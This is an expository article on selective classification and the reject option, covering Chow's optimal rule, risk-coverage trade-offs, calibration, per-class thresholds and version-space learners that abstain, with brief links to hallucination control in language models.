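# Selective Prediction and the Reject Option, from Chow's Rule to Bounded Hallucination in Language Models

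## What it means to abstain, and how errors are then counted

Selective prediction lets a prediction system decline to answer when its answer is too likely to be wrong. The older name for this is the reject option, and the idea goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957 and 1970. Where mistakes do harm, as in medical diagnosis, the system answers the cases it can handle and passes the others to a human expert. Researchers now apply the same idea to language models, which sometimes produce fluent but false statements. In every version, lowering the error rate means answering fewer questions. A promise such as "at most 5% wrong" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the 5% is a percentage of and how many questions the system left unanswered.

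To abstain is to give no answer to an input. "Reject" and "decline" mean the same thing.

### Classifiers and selective classifiers

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, a classifier for handwritten digits takes an image and returns a label from 0 to 9. A loss function ℓ measures how bad each mistake is. The simplest is the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of a classifier is its average loss over the inputs it will be used on. Under the 0/1 loss, this is its error rate.

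Write P(y | x) for the probability that the true label is y, given the input x. A hurried pen stroke might be a 1 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.4, meaning that of all the people who make exactly this stroke, 60% intend a 1. A classifier that returns "1" here has done as well as anything could, and it will still be wrong 40% of the time. The expected loss of the answer to a particular input, which Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, call the conditional risk, is

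r(x) = Σ_y P(y | x) · ℓ(y, f(x)).

Under the 0/1 loss this is 1 − P(f(x) | x), the chance that the answer is wrong. Outside textbook examples, the true probabilities are unknown, so a classifier works from estimates.

A selective classifier adds a second function. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define it as a pair (f, g), in which f predicts and g, the selection function or rejector, decides whether the prediction goes out. Usually g compares a confidence score κ(x) with a cut-off θ:

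g(x) = 1 (answer) if κ(x) ≥ θ, and g(x) = 0 (abstain) otherwise.

Two numbers then describe how the system behaves. Coverage, φ, is the share of inputs that it answers. Selective risk, R, is the average loss among the answered inputs only. With E for the average over inputs and their true labels,

φ = E[g(X)]

R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / φ.

Multiplying the second line by φ gives R · φ = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)], which under the 0/1 loss is the share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly. This follows from the rule for joint probabilities, because the probability that the system answers and is wrong equals the probability that it is wrong given that it answers, times the probability that it answers.

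A system that answers half its inputs and gets 10% of those answers wrong gives a wrong answer to 5% of all inputs. Either percentage could be called the "error rate", and papers report one or the other, so a reader has to check the denominator. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call the first selective risk and the second generalized risk. They point out that selective risk is the useful figure for a patient whose diagnosis the system has already accepted, while generalized risk measures the danger of an undetected failure for anyone who enters the system. A system can make its generalized risk small by rarely answering. If it answers one input in a hundred and gets every answer wrong, its generalized risk is 1% and its selective risk is 100%.

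### Ten answers and a moving cut-off

Suppose a classifier has produced ten answers, each with a confidence score, and seven of them are right. The table lists the answers from the lowest score to the highest, and each row shows what happens when the cut-off is set at that answer's score.

| Score and cut-off | This answer | Answers given | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong, as a share of all ten |
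|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | wrong | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30.0% | 30% |
| 0.42 | right | 9 | 2 | 90% | 22.2% | 20% |
| 0.51 | wrong | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25.0% | 20% |
| 0.62 | right | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14.3% | 10% |
| 0.70 | right | 6 | 1 | 60% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 0.78 | right | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20.0% | 10% |
| 0.86 | wrong | 4 | 1 | 40% | 25.0% | 10% |
| 0.90 | right | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.93 | right | 2 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
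| 0.97 | right | 1 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The risk-coverage curve plots risk (the sixth column) on the vertical axis against coverage (the fifth) on the horizontal axis. At the right-hand end, the system answers everything and the risk is 30%. As coverage decreases, the risk falls to 22%, rises to 25% and falls to 14%. It then returns to 25% at 40% coverage, because one wrong answer with a high score (0.86) stays in while correct answers with lower scores drop out. The risk falls to zero only when the cut-off passes that wrong answer. With thousands of answers the curve is smoother, but it need not fall at every step. The last column never increases as the cut-off rises, because a higher cut-off can only remove wrong answers from the count.

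The zero at the end is based on only three right answers, so it is weak evidence about the next one. Turning such a count into a guarantee about future inputs requires a separate argument and a larger set of labelled examples.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare each system with a perfect ordering, which ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If a classifier's accuracy without abstention is a, a perfect ordering makes no errors at any coverage up to a. At a higher coverage c, its accuracy is a/c. In this example a is 0.7, so a perfect ordering would have made no errors at 70% coverage, where the actual error rate was 14.3%. At 80% coverage, it would have made one error in eight answers instead of two. Both orderings rank the same answers, so the whole shortfall comes from how the scores order them.

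The choice of score can greatly affect the error rate at a given coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, compared two scores on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The first was the network's largest output value. The second came from running the network repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off and measuring how steady the top answer stayed. At 60% coverage, the network's error rate on the images it answered was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

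Franc and colleagues distinguish three ways to pick a point on the curve. An operator can set a reject cost, which is the penalty for abstaining when a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, and minimise the total penalty. In the table, a reject cost of 0.4 makes seven answers the best choice, with one error and three abstentions for a total of 2.2, against 3 for answering everything. The operator can instead cap the selective risk and take the largest coverage that respects the cap. A cap of 15% allows seven answers, and a cap of 10% allows three. Or the operator can fix a minimum coverage and accept the lowest risk available there. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, do this with a percentile, so that answering 70% of inputs means setting the cut-off at the 30th percentile of the scores on held-out data. Franc and colleagues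 prove that when the true probabilities are available, the same kind of rule, a cut-off on the conditional risk, solves all three problems. Chow had already derived it for the first.

A system that always abstains sits at the zero-coverage end of the curve and never makes an error. El-Yaniv and Wiener remark that zero risk is "trivially achieved" this way, though selective risk in the formula above becomes 0/0, which is undefined. Such a system is useless, so a risk figure shows little without a coverage figure.

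### Ranking and calibration

So far, the scores have only been used to rank the answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv require nothing more of a confidence score, so it need not be a probability. Yet people naturally read a score of 0.9 as "90% likely to be right". Scores are calibrated when this reading is correct, meaning that for every t, a fraction t of the answers with score t are right.

Ranking and calibration are different properties and are measured differently. Ranking is usually measured by AUROC, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The ten answers contain 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher score in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.76.

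For calibration the usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups by score, takes the gap in each group between the average score and the share that is right, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Split the ten answers into a top five and a bottom five. The top five have an average score of 0.888 and are right 80% of the time; the bottom five average 0.512 and are right 60% of the time. Both gaps are 0.088. Now change the scores and leave the answers alone:

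| Scores | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| All halved | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| All set to 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 |

Halving every score makes the scores poorly calibrated but doesn't affect abstention, since a cut-off of 0.31 now selects the same answers that 0.62 did before. Setting every score to 0.70, the overall accuracy, eliminates the calibration error, but the system can then only answer everything or nothing. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *CALIBER* (2026) both use this constant score to warn against judging confidence by calibration error alone.

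Both cases occur in practice. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested open language models from several families and found scores that separated right answers from wrong ones well but were badly calibrated. Conversely, when Wang and colleagues trained a language model with a reward for honest confidence, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted the few confidence values it used most often toward its average accuracy without getting any better at identifying its mistakes.

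Repairing calibration after the fact does little for abstention. Rabanser and Papernot show that any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the set of accepted answers, and hence the whole curve, unchanged. The most common repair, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities. It can reorder a few answers, but in their tests it improved calibration for all three image classifiers and left the distance from the perfect ordering largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance most, because averaging actually reorders the answers.

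Calibration matters when an operator sets the cut-off by interpreting the score as a probability, as in "answer only when at least 80% sure". An operator who instead tests different cut-offs on labelled examples kept out of training can rely on ranking alone. These examples are called a calibration set, even though the method does not need calibrated scores.

### Two reasons to abstain

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of abstention. A digit classifier makes an ambiguity rejection when it abstains because a stroke might be a 1 or a 7, and a novelty rejection when it abstains because the input is something other than a digit, such as a Greek letter.

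They trace ambiguity to two causes that more training data can't fix. The input may not determine the label, as with the pen stroke, or the classifier's model family may be too simple, for example one that can only draw straight boundaries when the true boundary is curved. Novelty has more varied causes, including broken sensors, inputs designed to mislead the classifier, and changes in the world since the training data was collected.

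The difference matters because a confidence score can detect ambiguous inputs well but unfamiliar ones poorly. On the ambiguous stroke, a decent classifier splits its probability between two labels, and the low maximum reveals the ambiguity. On the Greek letter, every available label is wrong, but the classifier must still spread its probability over the ten digits and may put nearly all of it on one. Rabanser and Papernot measured how unfamiliar inputs affect the curve, using photographs with increasingly severe corruption and tissue images from a hospital outside the training data. As the shift grew more severe, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below that of a perfect ordering. An error rate measured on familiar inputs therefore can't be assumed to hold on unfamiliar ones.

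### Language models and hallucination

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for each possible next fragment, picks a fragment, appends it, and repeats until the response is complete. The response can be any text rather than a label from a fixed list, so someone has to decide what counts as one answer and which answers are wrong.

The errors at issue, usually called hallucinations, are plausible statements that are false or that lack support in the reference used to check them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday, told it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A true statement that appears nowhere in the reference document counts as a hallucination if the test is support, but not if the test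 is truth, so rates from studies that use different tests are not comparable.

Controlled hallucination, for a language model, means keeping the rate of unsupported outputs below a level chosen in advance. Neuroscientists use the same phrase for an unrelated theory that perception is the brain's prediction, constrained by the senses. Abstaining for lack of knowledge is different from refusing a harmful request, which a model might be able to answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) discusses the first under model knowledge and the second under human values.

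## Chow's optimum reject rule

The reject option began with machines that read printed characters. Worn type, smudges and electrical noise make characters hard to tell apart, so a machine that must always name one will sometimes be wrong. Hong (1971), in *A Multiclass Sequential Hypothesis Test With Applications in Pattern Recognition*, describes the machine that engineers wanted. It would read the address on a letter and sort it by the postman's route, keep the chance of error at a level the user set, and reject as few letters as possible. Hong judged that only human sorters came close at the time. A clerk can sort a rejected letter in a few seconds, so rejecting it is better than sending it to the wrong street.

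Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading as a problem of statistical inference. A read head scanned the character and a delay line sampled the signal at several points, which turned the character into a list of numbers. Chow assumed that the style of type and the statistics of the noise were given, so the machine could compute the probability of each list of numbers given each character. Chow assigned a weight to every kind of misreading, rejection and correct reading, and defined the best machine as the one with the lowest expected weight. That machine had one channel for each character, one for rejection, and a network that compared the channels.

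Highleyman (1962) credited Chow with the general solution and singled out a simple case, in which every misreading has a loss of c, every rejection has a smaller loss of c₀, and correct readings have no loss. Only the ratio of the two losses affects the decision, so the rest of this derivation uses a loss of 1 for an error and d = c₀/c for a rejection.

Chow's second paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), examines how the error rate and the reject rate vary with d, and contains the relation between them that now bears Chow's name. Agrawala reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), when, by his account, only character reading, blood cell recognition and the recognition of isolated spoken words had reached commercial use.

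### Deriving the rule

Take an input x and suppose that the probabilities P(y | x) are known exactly. Answering with label y has an expected cost of 1 − P(y | x), the chance that y is wrong. The cheapest answer is the most probable label. Write m(x) for that label's probability:

m(x) = max_y P(y | x).

The best answer therefore costs 1 − m(x) on average, and abstaining costs d. The cheaper choice is to answer when 1 − m(x) ≤ d, that is,

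answer with the most probable label if m(x) ≥ 1 − d; otherwise abstain.

With a reject cost of d = 0.1, the machine answers only when its best label has a probability of at least 90%. The pen stroke that might be a 1 or a 7 has m(x) = 0.6, so the machine rejects it whenever d is below 0.4. With two labels, m(x) is never below 0.5, so the machine never rejects when d is 0.5 or more.

For each input, the rule compares the expected loss from classifying it with the loss from rejecting it, and requires no information about other inputs. Choosing the smaller loss for every input minimizes the total.

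### Why no other rule does better

Let e be the share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly, which is the generalized risk, and let ρ be the reject rate, which is 1 minus the coverage φ. The average cost of any system is then

e + d · ρ.

Chow's rule makes this sum as small as any rule can. Now take a competing rule with error rate e′ and reject rate ρ′. Since its cost can't be lower,

e + d · ρ ≤ e′ + d · ρ′.

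If the two rules have the same reject rate (ρ = ρ′), the reject terms cancel and e ≤ e′, so no rule with that reject rate makes fewer errors than Chow's. The two rules also have the same coverage, so dividing both error rates by it shows that no such rule has a lower selective risk either.

A swapping argument leads to the same conclusion. Chow's rule answers every input whose chance of error is at most d and rejects the rest. Any different rule with the same reject rate must swap some of the inputs that Chow's rule answers for an equal share of those it rejects, which can only add errors.

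Hong also derives a bound. No answered input has a chance of error above d, so the error rate satisfies e ≤ d · φ, and the selective risk is at most d. Limiting the chance of error for each answer is a stronger guarantee than limiting the average, but it depends entirely on the probabilities being correct.

*Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) proves a related bound for two classes. The reject rate ρ is at most e₀/d, where e₀ is the error rate when the system answers everything. This holds because the system would have answered each rejected input wrongly with probability at least d, so the rejected inputs alone would have contributed at least d · ρ to e₀. For example, a classifier that errs on 1% of inputs when it answers everything will reject at most 10% of inputs at d = 0.1.

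### How errors trade against rejections

Suppose an operator lowers the reject cost slightly, from d to d − δ. The system now also rejects the inputs whose chance of error lies between d − δ and d. If these make up a share Δρ of all inputs, the errors they would have produced lie between (d − δ) · Δρ and d · Δρ. As δ shrinks, the two limits meet, and the change in the error rate becomes

Δe = −d · Δρ.

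By Chow's relation, the slope at any point on a graph of error rate against reject rate is −d, where d is the reject cost that produces that point. Hong notes that the relation requires the reject rate to change smoothly with d.

The slope also determines how many more rejections it takes to remove one error: two at d = 0.5, ten at d = 0.1, and a hundred at d = 0.01. The first rejections remove the most errors because they fall on the inputs where the system is least sure. As the error rate falls, removing each further error takes more rejections.

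The relation has a practical use that mattered when every label meant a person looking at a character. An operator can measure a reject rate without knowing any correct labels, by counting how many inputs have m(x) below the cut-off. Doing this for many cut-offs gives the reject rate as a function of d, and the relation then gives the errors: each thin slice of inputs contributes its share of the data multiplied by its chance of error. Hellman and Raviv write the result for two classes using only the density f(w) of the largest probability, w = m(x):

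ρ = ∫ f(w) dw, from w = 1/2 to w = 1 − d

e = ∫ (1 − w) · f(w) dw, from w = 1 − d to w = 1.

Neither integral contains a true label. In practice, the second is the sum of 1 − m(x) over the answered inputs, divided by the total number of inputs. If a machine receives five characters and answers three, with probabilities 0.98, 0.95 and 0.92, it is expected to make 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.15 errors, which is an error rate of 0.15/5 = 3%.

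This calculation fails if the probabilities are wrong. If a system assigns 0.99 to answers that are right only 90% of the time, the calculated error rate will be 1% when the true rate is 10%, and no amount of unlabelled data will reveal the difference. The calculation therefore needs calibrated probabilities, not just a good ranking. A modest labelled sample is a useful check, because a gap between its error rate and the calculated one means the probabilities are off.

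### Two overlapping classes

Let an input be a single number x. Half of the inputs belong to class "plus", whose values follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The other half belong to class "minus", which has the same shape but a mean of −1. The ratio of the two densities at x is

exp(−(x − 1)²/2) / exp(−(x + 1)²/2) = exp(2x),

so the probability of plus is P(plus | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)). Without a reject option, the best classifier answers plus when x is positive and minus when it is negative. It errs when a plus input falls below zero, or a minus input above it, which happens 15.9% of the time.

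With d = 0.1, the rule answers plus when the probability of plus is at least 0.9, or odds of at least 9 to 1. Solving exp(2x) ≥ 9 gives x ≥ ln(9)/2 ≈ 1.10. By symmetry, the rule answers minus when x ≤ −1.10, and it rejects everything in between.

A plus input falls below 1.10 with probability 0.539 and below −1.10 with probability 0.018. The difference, 0.521, is the reject rate, and 0.018 is the error rate. Minus inputs have the same rates. Out of 1,000 inputs, the system rejects about 521, answers 461 correctly and gets 18 wrong. The selective risk is 18/479, or about 3.7%.

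On the rejected half of the data, the system would have made 141 errors and given about 380 correct answers, so it gives up nearly three correct answers for each error it avoids. Rejection is still worthwhile at this reject cost because it lowers the average cost per input from 0.159 to 0.018 + 0.1 × 0.521 = 0.070.

| Reject cost d | Rejects within this distance of 0 | Rejected | Wrong, as a share of all inputs | Selective risk |
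|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 20.5% | 7.7% | 9.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 33.4% | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 52.1% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 1.47 | 67.5% | 0.67% | 2.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.30 | 90.2% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

In every row with rejections, the selective risk is well below d. The reject cost d limits the chance of error on any single answer, and most answers are less likely to be wrong than that limit allows.

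The table also illustrates Chow's relation between the error rate and the reject rate. Lowering d from 0.5 to 0.3 removes one error for every 2.5 additional rejections, while lowering it from 0.05 to 0.01 removes one for every 37. The reject rates alone also bound the change in the error rate. The inputs that the system answers at d = 0.1 but rejects at d = 0.05 make up 15.4% of the data, and each has a 5% to 10% chance of error, so answering them adds between 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points to the error rate. The actual increase is 1.1 points, and smaller steps in d would narrow the range.

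The reject rate is high because the classes overlap, and better information about the input would lower it. Averaging four independent readings of the same input would halve the noise, which has the same effect as moving the class centres to plus and minus 2. At d = 0.1 the system would then reject 6.8% of inputs and err on 0.5%, compared with 2.3% if it had to answer everything. Hellman and Raviv show that for two classes the reject rate shrinks exponentially with the number of independent readings. A character rejected by a reading machine may therefore need another scan rather than review by a clerk.

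### A label the rule never gives

Hong objected that Chow's "optimum" concerns only the total number of errors. Many patterns of error have the same total, and a user may find some of them unacceptable. In Hong's example, three classes are equally common and the rule never detects one of them.

A simple example with letters reproduces the problem. Suppose a worn printer prints O, Q and D equally often, and each Q comes out as one of two smudges with equal probability. Of the Os, 60% produce the first smudge, and 60% of the Ds produce the second. The remaining Os and Ds are clean. Given the first smudge, O has a probability of 0.6/1.1 = 0.55 and Q has 0.45. The second smudge is the same, with D in place of O. Q is never the most probable letter, so the rule never answers "Q" at any reject cost d. At d = 0.1 it rejects both smudges, which make up 73% of all letters and include every Q. At d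 = 0.5 it reads every smudge as an O or a D, so it gets every Q wrong.

The proof of optimality still holds here. The problem is counting all errors equally, and the weights in Chow's 1957 paper already allow them to count differently. If misreading a Q is weighted twice as heavily as misreading an O, Q is the answer to the first smudge with the lowest expected loss, although abstaining may have a lower loss still. Hong preferred not to choose such weights and proposed a test that controls two probabilities for each letter, that of announcing it falsely and that of detecting it when it is there. Either way, a low overall error rate does not guarantee a low rate for a particular class, and abstentions can fall almost entirely on one group of inputs.

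### A price, a cap or a floor

Often nobody can name a reject cost. The harm of a missed diagnosis and the hour of a specialist's time come in different units, as Franc and colleagues point out. A cap on selective risk or a floor on coverage avoids the need for a price, and they credit both of these versions to Pietraszek (2005). Each version leads to its own cut-off:

| The operator sets | The system minimises or maximises | Cut-off on the chance of error |
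|---|---|---|
| A reject cost d | Minimises e + d · ρ | d itself |
| A cap λ on selective risk | Maximises coverage | At least λ, and usually higher |
| A floor ω on coverage | Minimises selective risk | The level that lets a share ω of inputs through |

Chow's 1970 paper dealt only with answers graded as right or wrong. Franc and colleagues proved that a cut-off on the conditional risk r(x) works for all three versions under any loss. Their proof also covers a fixed classifier that is not the best possible one, provided that r(x) is the true risk of that classifier's answers.

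In the example of the two normal classes, a reject cost of 0.1, a 3.7% cap on selective risk and a 47.9% floor on coverage all lead to the same system, which rejects every input whose chance of error exceeds 10%. Finding that threshold from the cap requires knowing how the risks are distributed over the inputs. An operator who wants a selective risk of 3.7% might mistakenly reject every input whose own chance of error exceeds 3.7%. The system would then reject 73% of inputs instead of 52%, and its selective risk would be 1.6%, because the safest answers lower the average.

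A complication arises when many inputs have exactly the same risk. Suppose 60% of inputs have a 2% chance of error and the other 40% have a 10% chance, and the cap on selective risk is 4%. Answering only the easier group gives a coverage of 60% and a risk of 2%, which leaves room to spare. Answering everything gives a risk of 5.2%, which breaks the cap. The optimal strategy answers all of the easier inputs and tosses a coin for each harder one. Let τ be the probability of answering a harder input. The cap is just met when

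(0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10 × τ) / (0.6 + 0.4 × τ) = 0.04,

which gives τ = 0.5 and a coverage of 80%. A floor of 80% on coverage leads to the same coin toss.

With a reject cost d, the system never needs to randomise. It rejects the whole harder group if d is below 0.1 and answers the whole group if d is above 0.1. At exactly 0.1, every choice has the same expected cost, so no reject cost singles out a coverage of 80% here. When the risks vary continuously, almost no inputs sit exactly at the cut-off, and randomisation is unnecessary. Where it is still used, two identical inputs can receive different treatment, which may be hard to defend to the patient disadvantaged by the coin toss. An operator can avoid randomising by accepting a lower coverage than the optimum.

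Test designers have recently returned to the priced version, by telling a language model how many points a wrong answer will cost.

### When the probabilities are estimates

Everything so far assumes exact probabilities, but a real system estimates them from examples. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, argue that Chow's rule is then no longer optimal. They consider two overlapping normal classes and assume that the estimates are good where the classes are well separated but poor where they overlap, which is where the rule has to decide what to reject. If the estimates are too high for one class and too low for the other, the system accepts inputs of the first class that it should reject and rejects inputs of the second that it should accept. Moving the single cut-off up or down corrects one mistake and makes the other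 worse.

Suppose the system in the earlier example overestimates the odds of plus by a constant factor of about 1.8, using exp(2x + 0.6) where the true odds are exp(2x). With a cut-off of 0.9, it now answers plus from x = 0.80 upward and minus from x = −1.40 downward, while the correct limits are 1.10 and −1.10. At x = 0.80 the system computes a 10% chance of error, but the true chance is 17%. It rejects 51.5% of inputs, about as many as before, yet its error rate rises from 1.8% to 2.2% and its selective risk from 3.7% to 4.6%. Its plus answers are wrong 5.9% of the time and its minus answers 2.3%. No choice of d fixes this, because any single cut-off rejects a range centred on −0.3, while the best range is centred on zero.

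As a remedy, Fumera and colleagues propose a separate cut-off for each class. The system finds the label with the highest estimated probability and answers only if that probability reaches the label's cut-off. In the example, cut-offs of 0.94 for plus and 0.83 for minus restore the limits of 1.10 and −1.10 exactly. This works because the estimates are wrong by the same factor everywhere. If the errors varied among inputs with the same predicted label, so that some risky inputs ranked above safer ones, no cut-off for that label could correct the ranking.

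Fumera and colleagues report a proof that, for any reject rate, there are class cut-offs with an accuracy on the answered inputs at least as high as that of Chow's rule. This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because setting all the class cut-offs to the same value gives Chow's rule, so the best set can't do worse. The more important questions are when class cut-offs do strictly better and whether anyone can find the right values from data.

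The search procedure starts with cut-offs so low that the system rejects nothing. At each step it tests raising each class's cut-off by various amounts and keeps the change that gains the most accuracy per additional rejection. It stops when no change improves accuracy without exceeding the permitted reject rate. The procedure doesn't guarantee the best set of cut-offs.

They tested it on satellite-style optical and radar measurements of farmland near Feltwell in England, with 10,944 pixels in five classes: sugar beet, stubble, bare soil, potatoes and carrots. They trained two classifiers on 5,124 of them. One classified each pixel by the labels of its 21 nearest neighbours in the training data, and the other was a small neural network. With both classifiers, the class cut-offs gave higher accuracy than a single cut-off for reject rates up to 20%.

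However, the comparison is biased towards the new method, because Fumera and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same 5,820 test pixels they used to measure accuracy. Five cut-offs can fit chance patterns in the test set more closely than one can, so part of the gain may disappear on new pixels. Measuring the real gain would require labelled pixels that were not used to choose the cut-offs.

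## Learners that answer only when they cannot be wrong

Chow's rule needs the probability of every label. A separate line of work, which began in 1988, assumes instead that the labels exactly follow a fixed rule from a family known in advance, such as all straight-line boundaries. The learner sees labelled examples but not the rule. If the assumption holds, a learner can be guaranteed to make no errors, and the open question is how often it must abstain to achieve this.

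### Reliable and useful learning

In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined learning from examples in a way that became standard. The examples come at random from an unknown source. The learner must, with high probability, find a rule that errs on only a small share of future inputs from the same source.

In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) define a learner that produces a program with three possible outputs: "yes", "no" and "I don't know". The learner is reliable if the program's "yes" and "no" answers are never wrong. A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this requirement, so they add a second. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random training examples, the program must output "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The first requirement keeps selective risk at zero, and the second makes coverage at least 1 − ε with probability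 at least 1 − δ.

Rivest and Sloan use a simplified version of the American tax rule for who counts as a dependant. The rule combines age, income, college attendance and family ties. Valiant had given strong evidence that no fast method can learn arbitrary rules of this kind from examples alone, so Rivest and Sloan have a teacher break the rule into lessons, such as "is my child or my parent" and "is under 19 or in college". Each lesson joins two known items with "and" or "or", so the learner can list every candidate and delete those that conflict with the examples.

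The learner keeps every survivor instead of picking one. In later lessons it uses only examples on which all the survivors from each earlier lesson agree, because the earlier values must be right for those examples. In a very rare case, such as an under-age great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died, the survivors may disagree, and the program outputs "I don't know". The learner can also trace the disagreement to a particular lesson and ask the teacher for more examples for that lesson.

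### Answering where all surviving rules agree

El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 paper, which defined the selective classifier, describes a learner that answers only when it cannot be wrong. The learner keeps every rule in a given family that fits all the training examples, a set known as the version space. It answers an input only if all these rules give the same label. Since the true rule is one of them, that label is correct. Later work calls this perfect selective classification.

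No other learner that guarantees zero errors can answer on more inputs. Suppose a learner answers "plus" on an input where two rules that fit all the data disagree. The rule that gives "minus" could be the true one, so "plus" could be wrong.

The learner can decide whether to abstain without listing the rules. For each new input, it adds the input to the training data with the label "plus" and checks whether any rule in the family still fits. It then does the same with "minus". If both versions have a rule that fits, it abstains. For straight-line boundaries, each check tests whether a line can separate two sets of points, which fast algorithms can decide. This selection function doesn't use a cut-off on a confidence score, so the learner may abstain on an input far from one classifier's line and answer on an input close to it.

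Suppose the inputs are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The true rule labels an input "plus" if it is at or above an unknown cut-point, and "minus" otherwise. If the largest minus example is 0.43 and the smallest plus example is 0.45, every cut-point between them fits the data. The learner therefore answers "minus" up to 0.43 and "plus" from 0.45, and abstains in between.

The expected width of the gap follows from a short calculation. The distance from c up to the nearest example exceeds t when all n examples miss the stretch from c to c + t, which has probability (1 − t)ⁿ. The average distance is therefore

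∫ (1 − t)ⁿ dt, from t = 0 to t = 1 − c, which equals (1 − cⁿ⁺¹) / (n + 1).

The distance down from c has the same average with 1 − c in place of c. Unless c is very close to 0 or 1, the powers are negligible, and the two distances add up to

expected share abstained ≈ 2 / (n + 1).

With 99 examples this is 2%. It is twice the average spacing between examples, because a wide gap is more likely than a narrow one to contain the cut-point.

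The learner never errs, whatever its training set, but the 2% abstention rate is an average. About one training set in twenty leaves more than 4.7% of inputs in the gap. A learner that always answers could put its cut-point in the middle of the gap and err on about 0.5% of inputs. The abstaining learner therefore abstains about four times for each error it avoids.

### How coverage depends on the family

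For a family with a finite number of rules, |F|, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ over n random examples,

φ ≥ 1 − (|F| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

A learner that always answers, using any one rule that fits the data, has an older guarantee. With the same probability, its error rate is at most (ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / n. The table compares the two guarantees for 10,000 examples and δ = 5%.

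| Rules in the family | Coverage with no errors, at least | Error rate when answering everything, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.3% | 0.08% |
| 10,000 | 30.7% | 0.12% |
| 1,000,000 | no guarantee | 0.17% |

The coverage guarantee weakens much faster as the number of rules grows, because it depends on that number rather than its logarithm. A learner needs only one nearly correct rule to answer everything with few errors, but it needs all the surviving rules to agree if it must never be wrong. If a million rules each err on a different 0.01% of inputs, there could be disagreement on every input.

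El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no guarantee for all finite families can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses a family in which each rule labels exactly one object "plus" and all the others "minus". Each minus example settles the label of only that object, and the remaining rules still disagree about every object not yet seen.

There are infinitely many cut-points, yet 99 examples settle 98% of inputs on average, so the number of rules alone does not determine coverage. With straight lines in a plane, however, coverage can be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener place all the inputs on two arcs that bulge toward each other, like back-to-back brackets, with the true boundary between them. Because the arcs bulge, a line can cut off any new point alone while leaving its neighbours on their own side. For every point outside the training data, therefore, some lines that fit the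 data classify it differently from others, however many examples the learner has. Yet with 10,000 examples, the standard bound for this family gives any line that fits them an error rate of at most 0.7%, with 95% confidence.

Coverage can be higher on less contrived data. If the inputs come from a fixed number of overlapping normal distributions and a straight boundary separates the labels perfectly, coverage approaches 100% as the number of examples, n, grows, because only the outermost examples of each class restrict the boundary and their number grows slowly. But the proven bound on the shortfall in coverage is proportional to (log n)⁴/n for two measurements per input and (log n)¹⁰⁰/n for ten. The bound for ten measurements guarantees nothing at any realistic sample size, although actual coverage may be much better. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) later tightened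 the general coverage bounds, typically by a logarithmic factor.

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. A label adds no information where all the survivors agree, so the learner requests labels only in the disputed region. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) notes that such a selective classifier can serve directly as the part of an active learner that decides which labels to request.

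### Inputs chosen by an adversary

These coverage results assume that future inputs come from the same source as the training examples. This assumption often fails when a program's own actions determine what it sees next. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a program looking for the cheapest of three routes. It tries the middle route, which costs 13, and uses what it observed there to estimate that the other two cost 14 each. One of them actually costs 12, but the program never discovers this because it keeps taking the middle route. If it had marked that route's cost as unknown, it would have had a reason to try it.

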